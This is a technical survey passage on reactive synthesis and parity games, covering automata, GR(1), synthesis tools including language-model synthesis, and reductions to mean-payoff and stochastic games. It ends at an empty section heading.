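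In 1969 Büchi and Lawrence Landweber used such automata to treat synthesis as a game. The environment chooses the inputs, the circuit chooses the outputs, and the automaton keeps track of the play. They proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy with finite memory, and gave an algorithm for finding it. If the circuit player has the winning strategy, that strategy is the circuit Church asked for, and otherwise no such circuit exists.

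The algorithm was far too slow to use. Finkbeiner explains in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems* that the complexity of translating formulas into automata outgrows every fixed tower of exponentials, and that Larry Stockmeyer predicted in 1974 that "any attempt to find an efficient algorithm for the problem is foredoomed". Amir Pnueli's 1977 proposal to specify programs in linear temporal logic (LTL) made the problem easier, because LTL can express less than Büchi's logic but its formulas have much smaller automata. In 1989 Pnueli and Roni Rosner showed that synthesis from LTL takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. They also found that the problem can become undecidable if the system consists of several processes that each see different inputs, even if there are only two.

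The last step was to replace Muller's condition with the simpler parity condition, which Thomas credits to Andrzej Mostowski and to Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla. In 1991 Emerson and Jutla proved that whichever player wins a parity game can win with a positional strategy.

### "Every request is eventually granted"

A bus arbiter with a single client illustrates the whole translation. The client may send a request at any step, and a grant in the same step counts as an answer. Finkbeiner uses a two-state deterministic automaton for this requirement. The state is "clear" when no request is waiting and "pending" when at least one is. A step with a grant leads to "clear", a step with a request but no grant leads to "pending", and a step with neither leaves the state unchanged.

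Let "clear" have priority 0 and "pending" priority 1. If every request gets a grant, the automaton returns to "clear" infinitely often, and the smallest recurring priority is 0. If some request never gets one, the automaton stays in "pending" from then on, and the only recurring priority is 1. The parity objective is therefore equivalent to the original requirement.

The arbiter also has hardware limits. Suppose that a grant keeps the line busy during the following step. When the line is free, the arbiter can grant or wait, and when the line is busy, it can only wait. In each step the arbiter picks its output first, and then the client decides whether to send a request. The product runs this hardware and the automaton side by side, with these moves:

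| State of the product | Priority | Arbiter's move | Next state without a request | Next state with a request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| free, clear | 0 | wait | free, clear | free, pending |
| free, clear | 0 | grant | busy, clear | busy, clear |
| busy, clear | 0 | wait | free, clear | free, pending |
| free, pending | 1 | wait | free, pending | free, pending |
| free, pending | 1 | grant | busy, clear | busy, clear |

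The combination "busy, pending" never occurs, because only a grant makes the line busy and a grant also clears the pending request.

Working backwards from the states with priority 0 gives a winning strategy. The arbiter can reach one of these states from "free, pending" in a single step by granting. The product moves from each of the other two states either to a state with priority 0 or to "free, pending", where a grant leads back to one. The arbiter therefore wins from every state by granting in "free, pending" and waiting in "free, clear". The finished controller consists of this rule and the three product states, and needs no other memory.

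An arbiter that grants whenever the line is free also wins, even though it ignores the client and alternates between granting and waiting, because the requirement doesn't forbid grants that nobody asked for. Finkbeiner makes the same observation about an arbiter with two clients, which can satisfy the specification by alternating between them. A designer who wants to avoid unnecessary grants has to add a requirement against them. An arbiter that makes the client wait 1 step, then 2, then 4 and so on also satisfies the objective, because parity sets no limit on the delay.

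### "If requests recur forever, so do grants"

This conditional requirement is weaker. An arbiter that ignores a single request and never receives another satisfies it but violates "every request is eventually granted".

An automaton for the conditional requirement only has to store what happened in the last step. Its state has priority 0 after a grant, 1 after a request without a grant, and 2 after a silent step. These priorities correspond to those for repairs, faults and normal operation in the earlier example. If requests and grants both eventually stop, only priority 2 recurs, and the run is good.

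Thomas works through the synthesis of a small circuit with a condition of this kind. The circuit must output 1 whenever the input is 1, must never output two 0s in a row, and must output infinitely many 0s if it receives infinitely many. A circuit that always outputs 1 meets the first two conditions but not the third. When the input is 0, the solution outputs the opposite of its last output, so it needs only one bit of memory.

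Two priorities are not enough for the conditional requirement. Every deterministic parity automaton that recognises it contains three nested loops. The automaton reads only silent steps on the innermost loop, silent steps and requests on the middle one, and grants as well on the outermost. The outermost loop lies in a set of states that the automaton cannot leave and in which it can get from any state to any other. This set contains another with the same properties when no grants occur, which gives the middle loop, and that one contains a third with the same properties when only silent steps occur, which gives the innermost.

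Repeating the innermost loop forever satisfies the requirement, repeating the middle one violates it, and repeating the outermost one satisfies it. Since each larger loop passes through all the states of the smaller one, its smallest priority cannot be higher than the smaller loop's. The smallest priority must therefore fall from an even number to an odd one and then to an even one, which takes three different priorities.

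The same argument works for longer chains of nested loops, so each additional priority makes it possible to express new requirements. Intuitively, the priorities encode exceptions to exceptions. For example, faults must eventually stop unless repairs recur, but recurring repairs are not enough if power cuts recur too.

### Why parity became the standard form

Muller conditions can also express every ω-regular requirement, but their winning strategies may need memory. Suppose the courier's field lies between two depots and the courier must visit both infinitely often. A positional strategy always leaves the field in the same direction and never reaches the other depot, so the courier has to remember which depot it visited last.

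McNaughton devised a general form of this memory, now called the latest appearance record, which also converts Muller conditions into parity conditions. It lists the automaton's states from most to least recently visited. At each step, the current state moves to the front, and the record stores its previous position, h. If only the states A and B recur, the others eventually stay at the back of the list. From then on, h is always 1 or 2, and it is 2 infinitely often. In general, the largest h that occurs infinitely often is the number of recurring states, and these states eventually occupy the first h places.

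For an automaton with n states, let the priority be 2(n − h) if the set of states in the first h places is on Muller's list, and 2(n − h) + 1 otherwise. Larger values of h give smaller priorities, so the largest recurring h determines whether the parity condition holds, and it holds exactly when the Muller condition does. With McNaughton's theorem, this shows that deterministic parity automata can recognise every ω-regular requirement. The conversion can make the automaton much larger, because n states have n! possible orders, or about 3.6 million for n = 10.

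Parity is also convenient when the players swap roles. The environment wins if the smallest recurring priority is odd, and adding 1 to every priority turns this into an ordinary parity objective. One theorem or algorithm therefore covers both players. Büchi objectives don't have this property, because adding 1 to their priorities 0 and 1 gives 1 and 2, which require that visits to the marked states eventually stop.

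The third advantage is that positional strategies suffice for both players. The usual proof, from a 1998 paper by Wiesław Zielonka that built on McNaughton's work, uses induction on the number of vertices. It assumes that the smallest priority in the game is even, and the same argument works for the odd case with the players' roles exchanged.

Let A be the set of vertices from which the agent can force the token to a vertex with the smallest priority. The computation of A starts with the vertices that have this priority. It repeatedly adds each agent vertex with at least one edge into the set, and each opponent vertex whose edges all lead into it, until the set stops growing. The agent can force the visit with a positional strategy by moving from each of its added vertices to one that joined the set earlier. No agent vertex outside A has an edge into A, and every opponent vertex outside A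 has an edge that stays outside. These vertices therefore form a smaller game, and by induction one of the players wins from each of them with a positional strategy.

Suppose first that the agent wins this smaller game from every vertex. It then wins the full game by moving towards a vertex of the smallest priority whenever the token is in A, and using its strategy for the smaller game otherwise. If the token enters A infinitely often, the smallest priority, which is even, recurs infinitely often. If not, the token eventually stays outside A, where the agent's strategy for the smaller game wins. The earlier moves don't matter because parity is prefix-independent.

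Now suppose that the opponent wins the smaller game from some non-empty set B. It also wins from B in the full game, because the agent has no edge from B into A. The opponent therefore wins from every vertex from which it can force the token into B. We remove all these vertices and apply the induction hypothesis to the rest. The agent's winning strategies there also work in the full game, because the opponent has no edge back to the removed vertices. The opponent's winning strategies work too, because it wins from any removed vertex to which the agent moves the token. In each case the winning player only needs to know the current vertex.

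This proof also gives an algorithm for solving parity games. *A Recursive Approach to Solving Parity Games in Quasipolynomial Time* (Lehtinen, Parys and colleagues, 2022) describes it as one of the fastest in practice, although its worst-case running time is exponential. For synthesis, positional determinacy means that the controller only has to remember the current state of the product, as in the arbiter example.

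### What no ω-regular requirement can express

An automaton cannot check averages, because its memory is finite. Suppose that an automaton with fewer than N states recognises "mean payoff at least 1/2" for rewards of 0 and 1. It must accept the sequence that repeats a block of N ones followed by N zeros. While reading the zeros in a block, it visits some state twice. If we insert into each block another copy of the zeros read between these two visits, the automaton still accepts, because it visits the same states infinitely often, but the mean payoff is now below 1/2.

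Finite automata cannot count without a bound, for a similar reason. To check "at no time have there been more grants than requests", an automaton would have to track an arbitrarily large difference. If it reads N requests followed by N grants, where N is at least its number of states, it visits some state twice during the requests. If the requests between these two visits are removed, it still ends in the same state, although there are now more grants than requests. Requirements with fixed bounds, such as "never more than three requests waiting" and "every grant comes within ten steps", are ω-regular, but the requirement that waiting times stay below some bound, which may differ from run to run, is not.

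An ω-regular requirement also has no degrees of violation. An arbiter that never grants one of its requests and an arbiter that never grants any both violate "every request is eventually granted". A designer can write several requirements and rank them, but the ranking comes from outside the automaton.

More memory would not help with requirements on probabilities or comparisons between runs. "With probability 0.99, every request is eventually granted" describes a policy and the runs it may produce, whereas a single run either contains an unanswered request or doesn't. Secrecy requires comparing runs. If the grants that one client sees must reveal nothing about another client's requests, then two runs that differ only in those requests must look the same to the first client. No single run can violate this condition, so it cannot be expressed as a set of good runs, even one that isn't ω-regular.

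### The cost of LTL and the GR(1) fragment

The doubly exponential complexity of LTL synthesis comes from two translations. The first turns a formula of length n into a nondeterministic Büchi automaton whose number of states can be exponential in n, because each state records a set of subformulas that the rest of the run must satisfy. The second makes the automaton deterministic, which can increase the number of states exponentially again. Shmuel Safra found an essentially optimal method for this in 1988, and Nir Piterman later adapted it to produce parity automata directly.

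Some requirements make this growth unavoidable. Suppose a system sends a series of n-bit codes, then a marker, and then a final code, which must match one of the earlier ones. An LTL formula can express this requirement in a length that grows only polynomially with n. But when a deterministic automaton reaches the marker, its state must record which of the 2ⁿ possible codes have appeared. There are 2 to the power 2ⁿ such sets of codes, more than four billion for n = 5.

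In 2006 Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar proposed avoiding such cases by restricting the specification language. Their fragment, generalised reactivity of rank 1 or GR(1), lets the designer state initial conditions, rules for single steps, and one conditional requirement. If each assumed environment event recurs forever, each of the controller's goals must too. "Every request is eventually granted" can be written in this form using the two-state automaton from the arbiter example, with the goal that the automaton returns to "clear" infinitely often.

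A GR(1) specification translates into a parity game with three priorities. One counter tracks the assumed events in order, moving on when the current one occurs and starting again after the last. A second counter does the same for the goals. The priority is 0 when the goal counter completes a round, 1 when only the assumption counter does, and 2 otherwise. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Roderick Bloem, Barbara Jobstmann and others, 2012) showed that the number of symbolic steps needed to solve such a game is at most quadratic in the number of states. A symbolic step processes a whole set of states at once, which matters because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of signals. Thirty on-off signals already have about a billion combinations.

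Bloem and others had used the method in 2007 to synthesise an arbiter for ARM's AMBA AHB bus, an industrial standard for communication between the parts of a chip. The standard allows up to 16 bus masters, components that can start a transfer and may compete for the bus. The specification assumes that the device on the other end of a transfer repeatedly signals that it is ready. Without this assumption, a single unresponsive device could block the bus forever, and no arbiter could guarantee every master a turn. Finkbeiner counts this arbiter, along with a driver for an Intel network card, among the first real design problems tackled with synthesis tools.

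Hadas Kress-Gazit, Georgios Fainekos and George Pappas applied GR(1) to robots in 2009. In one example, a robot in a workspace with 12 regions searches four of them for a character called Nemo. If it sees Nemo, it stops and turns on its camera, and if Nemo disappears, it turns the camera off and continues searching. The synthesised automaton selects the next region, and separate continuous controllers drive the robot there. The robot's region, camera and Nemo sensor have only 12 × 2 × 2 = 48 combinations, so the game is very small. Each additional on-off sensor would double the number of combinations, and a finer map would also increase it.

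### Controllers that make their assumptions false

A controller can satisfy a conditional specification by making its assumption false. Suppose that an arbiter can grant the line to the next client only after the current one releases it, and that clients release the line only after the arbiter acknowledges their transfer. The designer specifies that if clients release the line infinitely often, the arbiter must grant it infinitely often. An arbiter that gives one grant and never sends an acknowledgement satisfies this specification, because the client never releases the line and the assumption is therefore false.

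When releases replace requests, the three-priority automaton reads only silent steps after the first grant. Its only recurring priority is then 2, which is even, so the blocking arbiter wins. An arbiter that acknowledges every transfer and serves all clients in turn ranks no higher under the parity objective, so a synthesis algorithm may return either one.

The simplest remedy is to make assumptions only about events that the controller cannot influence. This is often impractical, since most environments react to what the controller does. In 2019, Rupak Majumdar, Nir Piterman and Anne-Kathrin Schmuck proposed another solution for GR(1), an algorithm that finds controllers that always leave the environment a way to fulfil its assumptions. The blocking arbiter violates this condition, because the client is waiting for an acknowledgement that will never come. The condition restricts the whole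 set of runs that a controller allows. A single run is not enough to check it, since either side could be at fault for a run without releases.

### Synthesis tools in 2025 and 2026

Synthesis tools have competed every year since 2014 in SYNTCOMP, the reactive synthesis competition. *SemML 2.0* (Křetínský, Meggendorfer and Prokop, 2026) compares the tool of that name with the main alternatives on the 1,585 LTL problems from the 2025 competition, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem. The tools had to decide whether a controller exists, build one as a state machine, and build one as a circuit. When no controller can satisfy the specification, the tools need only report this, but SemML 2.0 can also build a winning strategy for the environment.

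| Tool | Existence decided | State machine task solved | Circuit task solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| SemML 2.0 | 1,412 | 1,391 | 1,375 |
| Strix | 1,346 | 1,314 | 1,330 |
| ltlsynt | 1,319 | 1,204 | 1,213 |

These totals understate the differences between the tools. Every tool solved the same 924 problems in under ten seconds, and no tool solved another 128, so the totals can differ only on the remaining 533. Many real specifications are evidently much easier than the doubly exponential worst case.

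SemML follows the classical route from an LTL formula to a parity automaton and a game, but avoids building the whole automaton. It labels each state with the formulas that the rest of the run must satisfy, and a machine-learning model uses these labels to predict which moves are likely to win. The tool explores those moves first and regularly checks whether the part of the game it has built is enough to determine the winner. A wrong prediction can slow the search but cannot produce an incorrect controller, because a conventional game solver determines the final result.

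Large language models now solve more of these problems than the conventional tools. In *Natural Synthesis*, Schmitt, Cosler and colleagues (2026) give a language model the specification and ask it to write a circuit in the hardware language Verilog, or a strategy for the environment if no circuit can satisfy the specification. A model checker, a program that tests a design against a formula, then verifies the answer. If the answer is wrong, the language model receives a counterexample and tries again. With up to two corrections per problem, GPT-5.5 solved 1,467 of 1,586 problems from the 2025 competition, compared with 1,297 for ltlsynt and 1,295 for an earlier version of SemML. The comparison did not include SemML 2.0, which solved 1,375 on the circuit task in the separate test, also well below the language model's total.

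GPT-5.5 solved 1,392 problems at the first attempt, so most of its success did not depend on the feedback. The feedback helped Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro more, raising its total from 1,193 to 1,355. In an earlier test, reported in *Can LLMs Perform Synthesis?* (Egolf et al., 2026), GPT-5 solved only 229. Schmitt and colleagues attribute the difference to their use of Verilog, counterexamples and more reasoning time, and their support for specifications that no circuit can satisfy.

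This approach works because checking a circuit is much easier than finding one. Checking a finite-state design against an LTL formula takes polynomial space, while synthesis takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. The language model can therefore propose circuits with no guarantee that they are correct, as long as a reliable program checks them.

That safeguard is weaker when the specification leaves a number open, such as how many clients an arbiter serves. The problem is then undecidable in general, and the researchers could only test the models' designs for individual values. GPT-5.5 and Gemini each found designs that passed for 35 of 57 such specifications, and further feedback raised Gemini's total to 38.

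Schmitt and colleagues also replaced the formulas with ordinary English descriptions, using one fixed size for each of the 57 specifications. Gemini produced correct circuits for 31 of them directly, and for 30 when it first translated the description into a formula. The best conventional tool solved 19 from the original formulas. The researchers could check every circuit because they already had a formula for each description. A designer with only an English description would also have to check the formula, including whether the controller can make the formula's assumptions false.

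## 1993 to 2026: turning parity into payoffs, and the search for a fast algorithm

LTL synthesis leads to a parity game, so a synthesis tool needs a fast way to find the winner. In 1993 Allen Emerson, Charanjit Jutla and Prasad Sistla showed that finding the winner is equivalent, up to polynomial factors, to checking a finite system against a formula of the modal μ-calculus. This logic can express LTL and most other temporal logics used in verification. They also showed that a proposed winning strategy is easy to check, but nobody knew a fast way to find one.

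Much of the search for a fast algorithm since then has relied on numerical payoffs. A parity game reduces to a mean-payoff game, then to a discounted game, and finally to a question about the probability of reaching a target. Designers can also use these reductions to see the drawbacks of replacing a parity requirement with a reward.

### From priorities to rewards

Anuj Puri gave the reduction to mean payoff in his 1995 thesis, and Marcin Jurdziński built on it in 1998. In a game without chance that has n states and priorities from 0 to d, a state with priority p gets the reward

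(−1)ᵖ · nᵈ⁻ᵖ.

Even priorities earn something and odd ones cost something. Each step down towards priority 0 makes the amount n times larger.

Consider a simple cycle, one that passes through each of its states once per round, and suppose that its smallest priority p is even. At least one state on it earns nᵈ⁻ᵖ. There are at most n − 1 other states, and none costs more than nᵈ⁻ᵖ⁻¹, because an odd priority above p is at least p + 1. The rewards on the cycle therefore add up to at least

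nᵈ⁻ᵖ − (n − 1)·nᵈ⁻ᵖ⁻¹ = nᵈ⁻ᵖ⁻¹,

which is positive. If the smallest priority is odd, the same calculation with the signs reversed gives a negative sum. The sum is thus positive exactly when the smallest priority is even, and it is never zero.

This carries over from cycles to games because positional strategies suffice for both objectives. If the mean-payoff value is positive, the agent has a positional strategy that guarantees a positive average. Every cycle that the opponent can still reach then has a positive sum, since the opponent could otherwise repeat a negative one forever. The smallest priority on each of these cycles is therefore even.

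The agent still wins if the opponent never settles into a single cycle. If the smallest recurring priority were odd, the run would at some point leave a state with that priority and return to it without passing through a smaller one. The path between the two visits would contain a simple cycle whose smallest priority is odd, and no such cycle is left. By the same argument, the opponent wins if the value is negative. The agent therefore wins the parity game exactly when the value of the mean-payoff game is positive.

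A machine with three states illustrates the reduction. In the normal state, the environment decides whether the machine keeps running or develops a fault. In the fault state, the agent can wait, restart the machine without repairing it, or repair it. Restarting and repairing both lead back to normal operation. As before, a repair has priority 0, a fault 1 and normal operation 2. With n = 3 and d = 2, the reward is 9 for a repair, −3 for a fault and 1 for normal operation.

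| Simple cycle | Smallest priority | Sum of rewards | Mean payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation forever | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Waiting in the fault state forever | 1 | −3 | −3 |
| Normal, fault, restart | 1 | −2 | −1 |
| Normal, fault, repair | 0 | 7 | 7/3 |

If the agent always repairs, the environment can choose only between normal operation forever and the repair cycle, so the lowest average it can force is 1. If the agent always restarts, the environment can force −1, and if the agent waits, −3. The value is 1, so the agent wins by repairing. The powers of n are necessary because, if every even priority had payoff 1 and every odd one −1, the restart cycle would sum to 0 instead of a negative number.

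### What the reduction does not preserve

The reduction preserves the winner of the game, but a single run can have a negative average and still satisfy the parity objective. If the environment causes a fault after every normal step, and the agent spends four steps in the fault state before each repair, each round earns 1 − 12 + 9 = −2, but the run satisfies parity because repairs recur. Conversely, if a fault comes only after every fifth normal step and the agent always restarts, each round earns 5 − 3 = 2, but the run violates parity.

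An agent that only restarts may do better when faults occur by chance than when a worst-case opponent chooses them. Suppose each normal step leads to a fault with probability 1/10, and each repair attempt succeeds with probability 1/10 and otherwise leaves the machine in the fault state. An agent that always restarts spends an average of ten normal steps and one fault step per round, so its mean payoff is 7/11, or about 0.64. An agent that always attempts repairs spends an average of ten normal steps, ten fault steps and one repair step per round, so its mean payoff is (10 − 30 + 9)/21, or about −0.52. The policy with the best average therefore never attempts repairs and violates the parity objective with probability 1, although always attempting them would satisfy it with probability 1.

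Raising the reward for a repair from 9 to 40 corrects the ranking, but only for this success rate. If just one attempt in a hundred succeeds, 40 is too low. In a model with chance, rewards of this kind must depend on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent usually doesn't know.

### From averages to discounted sums

In 1996, Zwick and Paterson gave the next reduction, from mean-payoff games to discounted games, also without chance. If all rewards are integers between −W and W, a discount factor of γ = 1 − 1/(4n³W) is enough to recover the correct average payoff from the discounted game.

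To see why, let both players fix positional strategies. The run consists of a path followed by a cycle that repeats forever, with at most n states in all. Let μ be the mean reward on the cycle. Each reward differs from μ by at most 2W, and the differences cancel over every full round of the cycle, so the absolute value of their running total never exceeds 2nW. The discounted sum of the differences is a weighted average of these running totals, so it has the same bound. Multiplied by 1 − γ, the discounted sum of the rewards therefore differs from μ by at most 2nW(1 − γ), which is 1/(2n²) for the chosen γ.

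The means of two cycles are fractions with denominators of at most n. If they differ at all, they differ by at least 1/(n(n − 1)), which is more than twice the error. Discounting therefore cannot reverse the order of two different means, and optimal strategies for the discounted game are optimal for the average too. (The condition 1/(1 − γ) > 8Wn³ given earlier is also safe, but it asks for twice as much as necessary.)

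The last reduction rescales the rewards to lie between 0 and 1 and ends the game after each step with probability 1 − γ. When the game ends, the token moves to a target with probability equal to the current reward, and to a dead end otherwise. The probability of reaching the target then equals the rescaled discounted sum. This gives a simple stochastic game, which Anne Condon studied in 1992. In such a game, two players take turns, some moves are random, and one player tries to reach a target while the other tries to prevent it. If the rescaling maps a reward of 0 to 1/2, the agent wins the original parity game exactly when it can reach the target with probability above 1/2.

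The rewards (−1)ᵖ · nᵈ⁻ᵖ can fail in games that contain chance from the start, as the machine with random faults shows, so these games need a different reduction. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games*, by Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, replaces the priorities with small gadgets to produce a simple stochastic game in one step. Such a gadget can end the game with a tiny probability on each visit to a state, in a win if the state's priority is even and in a loss if it is odd. If smaller priorities have far larger probabilities of ending the game, the smallest recurring priority almost always decides the outcome.

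### The size of the numbers

For a game with ten states and priorities up to 4, the rewards for priorities 0 to 4 are 10,000, −1,000, 100, −10 and 1. W is therefore 10,000, and Zwick and Paterson's discount factor γ is 1 − 1/40,000,000, or 0.999999975. The effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) is 40 million steps, and a reward that far ahead still has 37% of the weight of an immediate one.

This guarantees the exact averages, but solving a parity game requires only their signs. The weights on a simple cycle sum to a non-zero integer, so their mean is at least 1/n in absolute value. The sign is therefore correct whenever the error 2nW(1 − γ) is below 1/n, which holds for any horizon above 2n²W, here 2 million steps.

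Particular games can need much less, but the usual discount factors can still fail. Suppose an agent can stay at home, in a state with priority 4, or leave through a state with priority 0 and enter a ring of eight states from which it can't escape. One state on the ring has priority 3 and the other seven have priority 4. Staying at home satisfies the parity objective and earns 1 per step. Leaving violates the objective but earns 10,000 once, followed by a net loss of 3 every eight steps. At γ = 0.999, staying is worth 1,000 and leaving about 9,600. Staying is better only when the horizon exceeds about 7,300 steps.

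Replacing a parity objective with a reward therefore works in principle for a deterministic game, but the reward may be useless in practice. The numbers also grow quickly. With 100 states and priorities up to 10, W is 10²⁰ and the guaranteed horizon is 4 × 10²⁶ steps, which would take about 13 billion years at a billion steps per second. Researchers later looked for other ways to construct rewards for learning agents.

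The reductions take polynomial time, because the size of a number in complexity theory is its length in digits. The largest reward, nᵈ, has only about d·log n digits, so a program can write down the mean-payoff game and the discounted game in polynomial time. An algorithm that solved either game in time polynomial in the number of digits would therefore solve parity games in polynomial time.

### Easy to check, hard to find

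A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a program can check in polynomial time, and in coNP if every "no" answer has one. Deciding whether the agent wins a parity game from a given state is in both. The proof is a positional winning strategy, for the agent if it wins and for the opponent if the agent loses. To check the agent's strategy, a program fixes the agent's moves and checks that no reachable cycle has an odd smallest priority, which takes polynomial time. The same argument works for mean-payoff games, because a program can find the cycle with the lowest or highest mean in polynomial time.

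Problems in both NP and coNP cannot be among the hardest in NP unless the two classes are equal, which most complexity theorists doubt. In 1998 Jurdziński sharpened the result by showing that the proof of each answer can be made unique. A player can have many winning strategies, but the equations for a discounted game have exactly one solution, so the list of vertex values can serve as the proof. Dorfman and Zwick describe mean-payoff games as "one of the simplest combinatorial problems with such a status".

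For a long time no known algorithm exploited this. Zwick and Paterson's method for mean-payoff games takes time polynomial in W itself, which is practical for small rewards. After the reduction from parity, however, W is nᵈ, so the method takes time exponential in d. Randomised methods do better when the rewards are large. *Improved subexponential analysis of the Random-Action-Removal algorithm* (Zwick, 2026) tightened the bound for a method that removes a random action, solves the smaller game and checks whether restoring the action would help. The method covers games with and without chance, and its running time is subexponential, meaning that the exponent grows more slowly than the size of the game.

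### Quasipolynomial time for parity games

In 2017 Cristian Calude, Sanjay Jain, Bakhadyr Khoussainov, Wei Li and Frank Stephan found a much faster algorithm for parity games. For a game with n states and d priorities, its running time is about n^(log₂ d + 6). This bound is called quasipolynomial because the exponent grows only logarithmically. For 1,000 states and 16 priorities it comes to 10³⁰ steps, which is far too large to be a useful guarantee in practice but much smaller than the 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹, that an exponential bound of 2ⁿ would give.

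To confirm that the agent is winning, an observer could remember the whole path, wait until a state repeats, and look up the smallest priority since that state's last visit, but there are exponentially many paths it might have to remember. Calude and the others instead look for a chain of moments in the run such that the smallest priority between each moment and the next is even. If the chain has more than n moments, the token is at the same state at two of them. The smallest priority between those two is the smallest of several even numbers, so it is also even, and the observer has found a cycle that is good for the agent.

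The observer can store a short record of about log₂ n entries instead of the chain itself. Entry i represents a chain of 2ⁱ moments by keeping only the smallest priority seen since the chain's last moment. Two chains of equal length merge into one of twice the length, much as a binary counter carries a digit. There are roughly d^(log₂ n), or equivalently n^(log₂ d), possible records. Running the record alongside the game turns the parity objective into the simpler aim of completing one long chain. A program can analyse this enlarged game in time proportional to its size.

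Other quasipolynomial algorithms followed, including the recursive one by Lehtinen and colleagues. In 2019 Wojciech Czerwiński and others showed that several of the new algorithms build, explicitly or implicitly, an automaton that reads a run and distinguishes games in which all cycles are even from games in which all are odd. They proved that every such automaton needs a quasipolynomial number of states, so no algorithm of this type can run in polynomial time. Their theorem left open whether a different kind of algorithm could.

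Later work indicated that these methods do not extend to mean-payoff games. The record used by Calude et al. relies on the smallest of several even priorities being even, however many moves separate them. Mean payoffs depend on sums, where the number of moves matters because a long run of small losses can cancel one large gain.

In November 2025, *Attractors Is All You Need* (van der Heijden, 2025) announced a polynomial-time algorithm for parity games. Its running time is proportional to n²(n + m), for n states and m edges. Attractors are sets from which a player can force a visit, like A in Zielonka's proof. Specialists did not treat the problem as solved. Nearly a year later, *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) mentions only quasipolynomial algorithms as known for parity games.

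### Why policy iteration is usually fast

Policy iteration for games improves one player's strategy, computes the opponent's best reply and repeats. It solves most practical mean-payoff games quickly, but can take exponential time in the worst case. Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo (2026) offer an explanation in *Algorithms with Smoothed Polynomial-Time Complexity for Deterministic Discounted-sum and Mean-payoff Games*. In their analysis, an adversary chooses the graph and the rewards, and random noise then changes every reward slightly. A variant of policy iteration solves the resulting game in expected time polynomial in the size of the game and the inverse of the noise level.

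Their variant restarts policy iteration with discount factors γ that approach 1 in fixed steps, 1 − e⁻¹, 1 − e⁻² and so on. Near-ties between actions force γ extremely close to 1, but noise makes them unlikely. Bruno Loff and Mateusz Skomra reached similar results independently in *Smoothed analysis of policy iteration and value iteration* (2026). Their 2024 result covered only games in which all vertices have the same value, and it guaranteed a fast run only with high probability. Expected polynomial time is a stronger guarantee, because an algorithm that is usually fast can still have exponential expected time if its rare slow runs are slow enough.

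The explanation does not extend to parity games through Puri's rewards. Scaled to lie between −1 and 1, the rewards in the ten-state example are 1, −0.1, 0.01, −0.001 and 0.0001. Noise of one per cent would swamp the last two and could change the winner. The noise must be well below n⁻ᵈ to preserve the winner, and the running time then contains a factor exponential in d. Random transitions are also an obstacle, because policy iteration can take more than polynomial time on MDPs even after such noise, as Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo note.

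### October 2026: quasipolynomial time for payoffs

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, produced by an internal model. Fortnow (2026) called them a "treasure trove" in *Open No More*. His *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), which catalogues the results in theoretical computer science and neighbouring fields, lists quasipolynomial algorithms for mean-payoff, stochastic and parity games. According to Soleymani and Farina, the preprints cover mean-payoff games with and without chance, and games that combine a mean payoff with a parity condition. Mean-payoff games thus got a quasipolynomial algorithm nine years after parity games did.

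Soleymani and Farina found another at the same time. They start from a map that takes a list of guesses for the values of all vertices and returns an updated list. In a discounted game, the updated guess for a vertex is the best that its owner can get from the immediate reward plus γ times the current guess for the next vertex. The largest error after an update is at most γ times the largest error before it. Repeating the update therefore converges to the true values, which are the only list that the map leaves unchanged.

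This is very slow when γ is close to 1. In the ten-state game with a horizon of 40 million steps, an error of one millionth of the range of possible values is small enough to identify the winner, but guaranteeing that accuracy by plain repetition takes more than 500 million rounds.

Soleymani and Farina instead enclose the unknown list of values in a cube with one dimension per vertex. In each round, they move one of the two opposite faces in every dimension inwards by an eighth of the cube's side. About 100 rounds give the same accuracy, whatever γ is. The hard part is choosing which faces to move without cutting off the true values. A face is safe to move unless the true value lies within an eighth of the side from it, so if the value is further than that from both faces, either can be moved.

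To make this choice, the algorithm splits the dimensions into a narrower half and a wider half. It solves a smaller problem for each half while holding the other half at the centre of the cube. This gives a test that is reliable only when the true value is extremely close to a face. The algorithm then uses boosting, a technique from machine learning, to combine many such tests by majority vote until the result is reliable enough to move the faces.

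For a game with n vertices and numbers of polynomial length, the running time is about n to a power proportional to log² n. Chen, Li and Yannakakis had already shown that a polynomial number of evaluations of the map is enough, but choosing where to evaluate it still took exponential time.

OpenAI's algorithms rely on the fact that raising the guesses for some vertices never lowers the updated value of any vertex. Soleymani and Farina's method doesn't need this property, so it works for every map that never increases the largest error. It also approximates the values of Shapley's discounted games, in which the players move simultaneously.

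### November 2026: polynomial time

On November 24 OpenAI released more papers, including two on linear programming, the problem of maximising a linear function subject to linear inequalities. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False* (Kalai, 2026) lists them among the major advances in that field, along with a polynomial-time algorithm for finding optimal strategies in zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information. In these games two players take turns and always know the current state, and one player's gain is the other's loss.

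Kalai's list gives this result in one line without naming a payoff, but the result applies to parity and mean-payoff games whichever of the usual payoffs it covers. In 2009 Daniel Andersson and Peter Bro Miltersen showed that turn-based stochastic games with parity, mean-payoff, discounted and terminal payoffs are equivalent up to polynomial time. A terminal payoff depends on where the game ends, as in a simple stochastic game. A polynomial-time algorithm for any one of these payoffs therefore gives one for all the others. The one exception would be an algorithm for a discount factor fixed in advance, a case Thomas Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick had already solved in 2013.

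Parity games and mean-payoff games, with or without chance, can therefore be solved in polynomial time. The games without chance are special cases, and the same conclusion follows from the chain of reductions from parity games through mean-payoff and discounted games to simple stochastic games. Papers from earlier in the autumn, including those by Dorfman and Zwick and by Asadi, Chatterjee and Luo, still describe the question as open. Finding strategies is still as hard as solving a mean-payoff game from scratch, as Dorfman and Zwick showed, but both tasks now take polynomial time. The 2019 barrier also still holds, so the new algorithm cannot use the automata that Czerwiński and the others studied.

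Synthesis from LTL remains hard. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the game graph, but the graph can be doubly exponential in the length of the formula, and Pnueli and Rosner's lower bound for the whole synthesis task still holds. The result matters most to a designer whose game graph has a manageable size but many priorities or widely varying rewards, because these can no longer make the running time exponential.

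### Linear programming with very long numbers

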